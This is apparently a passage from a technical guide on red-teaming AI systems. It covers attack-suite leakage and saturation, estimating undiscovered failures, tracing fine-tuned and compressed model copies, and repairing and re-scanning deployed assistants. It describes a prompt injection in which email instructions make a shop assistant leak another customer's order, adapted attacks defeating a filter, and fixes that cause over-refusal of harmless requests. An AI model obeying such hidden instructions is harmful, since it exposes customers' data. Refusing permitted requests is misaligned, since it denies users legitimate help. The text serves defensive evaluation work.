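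### How attack suites age

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models score so similarly that it can no longer distinguish them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that 29 of the 60 benchmarks in that study were highly or very highly saturated. Age was the strongest predictor of saturation. In an attack suite, saturation would mean that nearly all new models resist nearly all the prompts. This could happen because the models have become safer in general or because they have learned to refuse those particular prompts.

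Test questions often end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found leaked examples by showing models a few questions from a test and letting them continue. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. 96% of the examples in HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a science test, had leaked.

These were tests of ability. Leakage from attack suites is harder to establish, but it is clearly possible. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found 1,803 responses to jailbreak attempts in JailbreakBench's public repository, stored as plain text that anyone collecting training data could copy. Chao and colleagues suggest using the published attacks to train models to resist jailbreaks, but a model's score on those same attacks would then mean little.

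Attack detectors can have the same problem. In *GuardNet* (2026), the detector protectai-v2 had an F1 score of 1 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0 on requests from JailbreakBench. Memorisation may explain part of the drop. But the JailbreakBench requests are plain harmful questions without jailbreak wording, so a detector trained to recognise attack techniques might miss them even if it had memorised nothing.

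The evidence is mixed on whether keeping the prompts secret makes a benchmark useful for longer. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) scored 26 benchmarks and concluded that those with poor longevity would last much longer if their developers kept more material confidential. But in the study of 60 benchmarks, private tests were about as saturated as public ones. Secrecy can stop a model from memorising the exact prompts, but developers can still train on similar ones, and models can still improve in general.

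MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret to limit misuse and stop developers from training on them. It also runs each harmful request with and without a jailbreak, and across eight models the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse the prompt regardless of its content, though evaluator errors or real robustness could also explain the result. A model that recognises only familiar styles could still fail against a jailbreak written in a new one.

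### Fixed and adapted attacks

A fixed attack suite tests a defence with prompts written without knowledge of it. Research in 2025 found that attacks adapted to a defence often defeated it even when fixed attacks had mostly failed.

*AutoDojo* (2026) gives a more recent example from AgentDojo's environments, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a filter called PIGuard. With the filter on, the fixed attack never succeeded, but adapted attacks succeeded in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% in banking. The adapted attacks succeeded more often against the filtered model than the fixed attack did against the unfiltered one. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

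A coverage table should record whether each attack was fixed or adapted to the system under test. A 0% success rate for fixed attacks is useful for checking that an old problem has not returned after an update, but it does not show how the system would fare against someone who has studied its defences.

### Estimating what two scans missed

Comparing the failures found by two scans of the same model can give a rough idea of how many remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

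Suppose scanner A finds 60 failures, scanner B finds 50, and 20 of these are the same. Together they have found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 distinct failures. Scanner A found 20 of B's 50, or 40%. If B's failures are a fair sample of all the failures, then A has found about 40% of the total, which gives

estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150.

The scanners have therefore missed about 60 failures and found about 60% of the total. Because they found so few of the same failures, the estimate is imprecise, with an approximate 95% interval of about 110 to 185 for the total.

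The calculation assumes that the scanners are independent, meaning that a failure found by A is no more likely than any other to be found by B. Shared prompts break this assumption. Suppose the model has 150 failures, but both scanners take many of their prompts from the same public list and 40 of their findings coincide. They have now found only 70 distinct failures, and the formula gives a total of 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75. Coverage appears to be 93% but is actually 47%.

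Such sharing is common. Chao and colleagues took 18% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests from an older collection, AdvBench, and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. Mazeika and colleagues had modelled 200 of HarmBench's requests on AdvBench and the same competition. Different scanners may also use the same published jailbreaks, even if their developers don't work together.

The estimate can be wrong even when the scanners' prompts are independent. If neither scanner tests Swahili, the estimate leaves out any failures that occur only in Swahili. Some failures are also so easy to trigger that almost any scanner finds them, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Scanners that test entirely different things have less overlap, which raises the estimate. HarmBench and AgentDojo share no cells on the grid, so they might find no failures in common, and the formula would then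 divide by zero.

False successes usually raise the estimate, because two evaluators are unlikely to make the same mistake unless they work in similar ways. If 10 of scanner A's 60 findings are false and B reported none of them, the corrected estimate is 50 × 50 ÷ 20 = 125. The team also has to decide when two findings count as the same failure. Requiring identical wording would produce almost no overlap, while treating all role-play jailbreaks as one failure would produce too much.

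A team using this method should check its findings by hand, write down its matching rule, and trace where each scanner's prompts came from. It can then repeat the calculation without the prompts that share a source. If the estimated total rises sharply, the original overlap came largely from those prompts. Even the new estimate applies only to the kinds of attack, languages and parts of the application that both scanners could reach.

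## Finding affected systems, fixing them and scanning again

After confirming a failure in a model, a team has to find every system that uses the model or an altered copy of it. The team then has to choose a fix, which may work only some of the time, and scan again.

Suppose the online shop's team has confirmed that instructions hidden in an email can make its assistant reveal another customer's order. The shop may also use the same model to sort returns, a compressed copy in its warehouse, and a purchased product built on a fine-tuned version. Any of these could have the same vulnerability. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that jailbreaks developed on a base model work better on models fine-tuned from it than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models do.

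### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials lists models and datasets as well as software packages. CycloneDX and SPDX, the main file formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for AI. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what such a record should contain. For each model, the list includes a version, a producer, a hash (a checksum of the file) and its lineage, such as the model it was fine-tuned from. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) gives broader guidance, which is also voluntary. This guidance covers AI software and hosted services too, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

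Records on public hubs fall well short of these lists. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. They used an OWASP tool that reads a model's public page, writes a CycloneDX file and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54 and the highest was 69. Every file gave the model's name and version, but only 39% named a dataset and 10% covered safety risks. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

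Some of these gaps probably come from the tool. For example, none of the files recorded an intended use, although many model pages describe one. The fields Erfan and colleagues counted also do not include the parent model, which the shop needs to find descendants.

### Tracing fine-tuned and merged models

Hugging Face has a separate field for the parent model, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a study in which more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) searched the text of models' pages for model names and found the right parent in 54% of 2,055 test cases. All of these models had a known parent, so the method would probably do worse on models whose parent is unknown.

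A model's weights also contain evidence of its parent, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model and compares the sample with stored ones from 37 well-known base models. In a test on 15 models, it identified the correct parent for all 13 that had one among the candidates and made no false matches, but 13 cases are too few to rule out a miss rate of about one in five. It can also estimate the proportions of a merged model, which combines the weights of several others. It cannot detect distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's outputs, because the new model's weights need not resemble the old ones.

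Once the team knows the parent, it knows which systems to test, but not whether they are vulnerable. A descendant can also have weaknesses that its parents lack. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that merging components can invalidate the assumptions behind each component's safety tests.

### Signatures and compressed copies

Model signing lets a user check who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format. The publisher lists the hash of every file and signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Like a matching checksum, a valid signature does not rule out a backdoor.

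NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual step. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, proposes building on signatures to create tamper-proof records of a model's metadata.

A signature on the original weights does not cover a compressed copy, which is what many people run. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for compressed models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate its files exactly from the original weights and so confirm that nobody had altered them. One reason is that GGUF has no field for the software environment that produced the file.

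Liu and Tsai tried to recreate files from four repositories that published most of the details. Those details alone reproduced none of the files in the most common compressed format. The problem is fixable, because when they added two missing settings, they reproduced 7 of 8 files exactly.

A team that compresses or fine-tunes its own models can avoid the problem by recording the parent model's hash, the tool and settings used, and the new file's hash. For models with no such record, the most direct check is to run the confirmed attack on every system that might be affected.

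### What each fix leaves exposed

The table compares the fixes available to the shop or its model provider.

| Fix | What it changes | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model's weights | Variants of the attack, and copies of the old weights |
| Input or output filter | What reaches the model or the user | Attacks adapted to the filter, and routes that bypass it |
| New system prompt | The operator's instructions | Attacks that override instructions, and other products that use the model |
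| Fewer permissions | What the assistant can read or do | Misuse of the access that remains |
| Withdrawal | Whether the model is in use | Copies that other people have downloaded, and any weaknesses in the replacement |

A new system prompt is the easiest fix, but it may not stop enough attacks. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), a safety prompt lowered the attack success rate on three open models from about 70% to between 28% and 57%. A small learned prefix, which the model processes before the user's prompt, lowered it to 0%. That result covers only the attacks tested, and someone who knew about the prefix might find others that work. Filters are also vulnerable to adapted attacks, which got past PIGuard in AutoDojo's tests.

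The shop could also reduce the assistant's permissions by changing its order search so that the assistant can open only orders belonging to the person who sent the email. The model might follow hidden instructions as often as before, but it could no longer fetch another customer's order. Ordinary software enforces this limit, so the team can test it like any other access control. An attacker might still get the assistant to give a customer false information about a refund, so the shop would probably want a filter as well.

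### Fixes that miss variants or block harmless requests

A fix can block the reported prompt and still be a poor repair. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods of activation steering on four small language models, using 50 confirmed jailbreaks for each. These methods adjust a model's internal activations while it runs to make it refuse harmful requests.

For every jailbreak, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote 10 harmless prompts, half with the same structure as the original and half with the same alarming words. A question about how to make a weapon might become one about the weapon's history. The researchers counted how many harmful prompts each repaired model refused and how many harmless ones it accepted. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table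 shows five of the sixteen combinations.

| Model | Steering method | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts accepted, before and after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | AlphaSteer | 40% → 93% | 99% → 94% | −4.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | CAST | 32% → 68% | 99% → 91% | −1.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CAST | 31% → 82% | 97% → 71% | −0.1 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | AdaSteer | 18% → 88% | 99% → 87% | −4.0 points |
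| Gemma 3 4B | AST | 18% → 87% | 99% → 28% | −17.2 points |

No combination refused more than 96% of the harmful prompts. With CAST, Llama 3.1 8B kept almost the same MMLU score but refused 29% of the harmless prompts, up from 3%. A team that checked only the original jailbreaks and a general benchmark would have missed this increase in refusals.

The harmless prompts were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so ordinary customers would see far fewer refusals than these figures suggest. The results also come from small models and one family of fixes. Retraining or filtering could work better or worse, but the same test could evaluate both.

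### Fixes that later training weakens

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if the training data is harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models on several datasets. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 runs. The share of harmful requests the models complied with rose by a median of 22 percentage points.

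Datasets for a single task mostly had little effect, except for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which raised compliance in one model by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found that GSM8K substantially weakened safety in two other models, so using a narrow dataset does not guarantee that a model will stay safe.

Both studies measured refusals in general, not whether a particular repair survived, but a repair that relies on refusal could weaken in the same way. Fine-tunes of the same model on the same data with different random seeds differed in harmful compliance by up to 26 points, so a team should scan the exact version it plans to release.

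### A release check

The team should set its pass marks before the scan, because people are tempted to excuse a narrow failure after seeing the result. Severe failures, such as revealing a customer's data, need a stricter limit than minor ones, such as a rude joke, which can be listed for later repair. The check also needs a limit on refusals of harmless requests, because otherwise an assistant that refuses everything would pass.

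The attacks should come from two sets. A regression set contains every failure the team has confirmed, so that the team will notice if an old problem returns. PatchBench's mix of harmful variants and harmless neighbours is a good template for each entry. A hidden set contains attacks that the people working on the fix have not seen, because they could otherwise tune the fix to the test. If a release fails, those people will learn something about the hidden attacks, so the team should replace some of the attacks before the next attempt.

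The regression set can also show what an update has broken. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses a measure called the negative flip rate:

negative flip rate = cases handled correctly before the update but not after ÷ all cases.

Suppose an assistant handles 950 of 1,000 cases correctly before an update and 960 after it. The update might have fixed 25 cases and broken 15 others, for a negative flip rate of 1.5%. If the 15 include a data leak, the update has made the assistant less safe, even though it handles more cases correctly overall. Because a language model's answers vary, some cases will flip by chance, and the team should rerun those that flipped before attributing the failures to the update.

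The shop can use the regression set for the small scan it runs after every change, including changes to numerical precision or permissions, and run the hidden set only for releases.

### One pass-or-fail decision

Suppose the shop tries a filter and a new system prompt first. It blocks a sender after 10 suspicious emails, and it will accept at most a 5% chance that one of the 10 reveals another customer's order. If p is the success rate per email, the limit is

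1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.5%.

The team decides in advance to send 3,000 different hidden emails, once each, and to pass the release if the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is below 0.5%. At half a cent each, the calls cost $15.

The attack works 9 times, an observed rate of 0.3%. That rate is below the limit, but the release fails because the interval, 0.16% to 0.57%, extends above it. The release would have passed if the attack had worked seven times or fewer.

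A test of 1,000 emails would have been too small, because a single success would have failed the release. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1%, well within the limit, would then fail almost two times out of three. With 3,000 emails, it would pass about 99% of the time.

The team should change the assistant, for example by restricting the order search, and then run the whole check again with some new hidden emails. As in the earlier tests, the emails should come from many templates. The team should not simply keep sending emails until the interval drops below 0.5%, because repeated checking gives a bad release more chances to pass.

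### Missing tools

Several tools that would make this process easier are missing or only partly built.

A shared, machine-readable record of a model failure should give the hash or dated snapshot of the model, its known parents, the type of attack, the number of attempts and successes, and the evaluator. A scanner could compare this record with an organisation's bills of materials and list the systems that need testing. Parts of such a record already exist. CycloneDX and SPDX can describe the models, and FLARE-AI produces machine-readable flaw reports. The G7 group wants AI bills of materials connected to vulnerability scanners but leaves the implementation to others.

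Software suppliers can state that a known flaw does not affect their product by issuing a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which is machine-readable. For a model, "not affected" would need a measured limit and an expiry condition. For example, a shop using the model might state that an attack succeeded in none of 3,000 attempts against a named snapshot with the shop's filter on, and that the result lapses if the snapshot or filter changes. The closest element in the G7 list is "vulnerability referencing", a link to a database with information on whether attackers can exploit known flaws in the model. A plain web link satisfies this element, so a scanner may have no data it can interpret.

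**Version notices from model providers.** Customers need to know when a model has changed so that they can scan it again. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine model developers publish release notes, but only two flag changes relevant to safety and only two offer a machine-readable feed. They propose that a large change in capabilities or refusals should require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour should require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or system prompt should require a notice within a fixed period. The EU AI Act already requires documentation and monitoring after release for general-purpose models, but Abraham and Bucknall note that such rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a developer must test again.

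**A public benchmark can test the scanners themselves.** *RealVuln* (2026) does this for tools that look for flaws in source code. It runs 15 scanners on the same code with known flaws, counts false alarms as well as detections, and lets others add scanners and test cases. An earlier benchmark it cites shows why this is needed, since the best of 36 code scanners found only 22.7% of the known flaws.

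For models, TrojAI scored backdoor scanners and PickleBench scored file scanners. Behavioural scanners are harder to score without a full list of a model's weaknesses. The MLCommons benchmark from Maple and colleagues scores AI systems, not scanners. The minimum accuracy that Brokman and colleagues propose for evaluators would be a useful entry requirement. Erez and colleagues have built a method for finding unreliable evaluators.

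A fuller benchmark could give every scanner the same query budget and the same set of models, some with planted weaknesses and some known to resist the same attacks. It would report how many weaknesses each scanner found, how many of its reported successes were false and what the scan cost. The organisers would have to keep some models secret so that developers could not tune their scanners to them. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, so the benchmark should also include failures that people discovered in real models, as PatchBench does.
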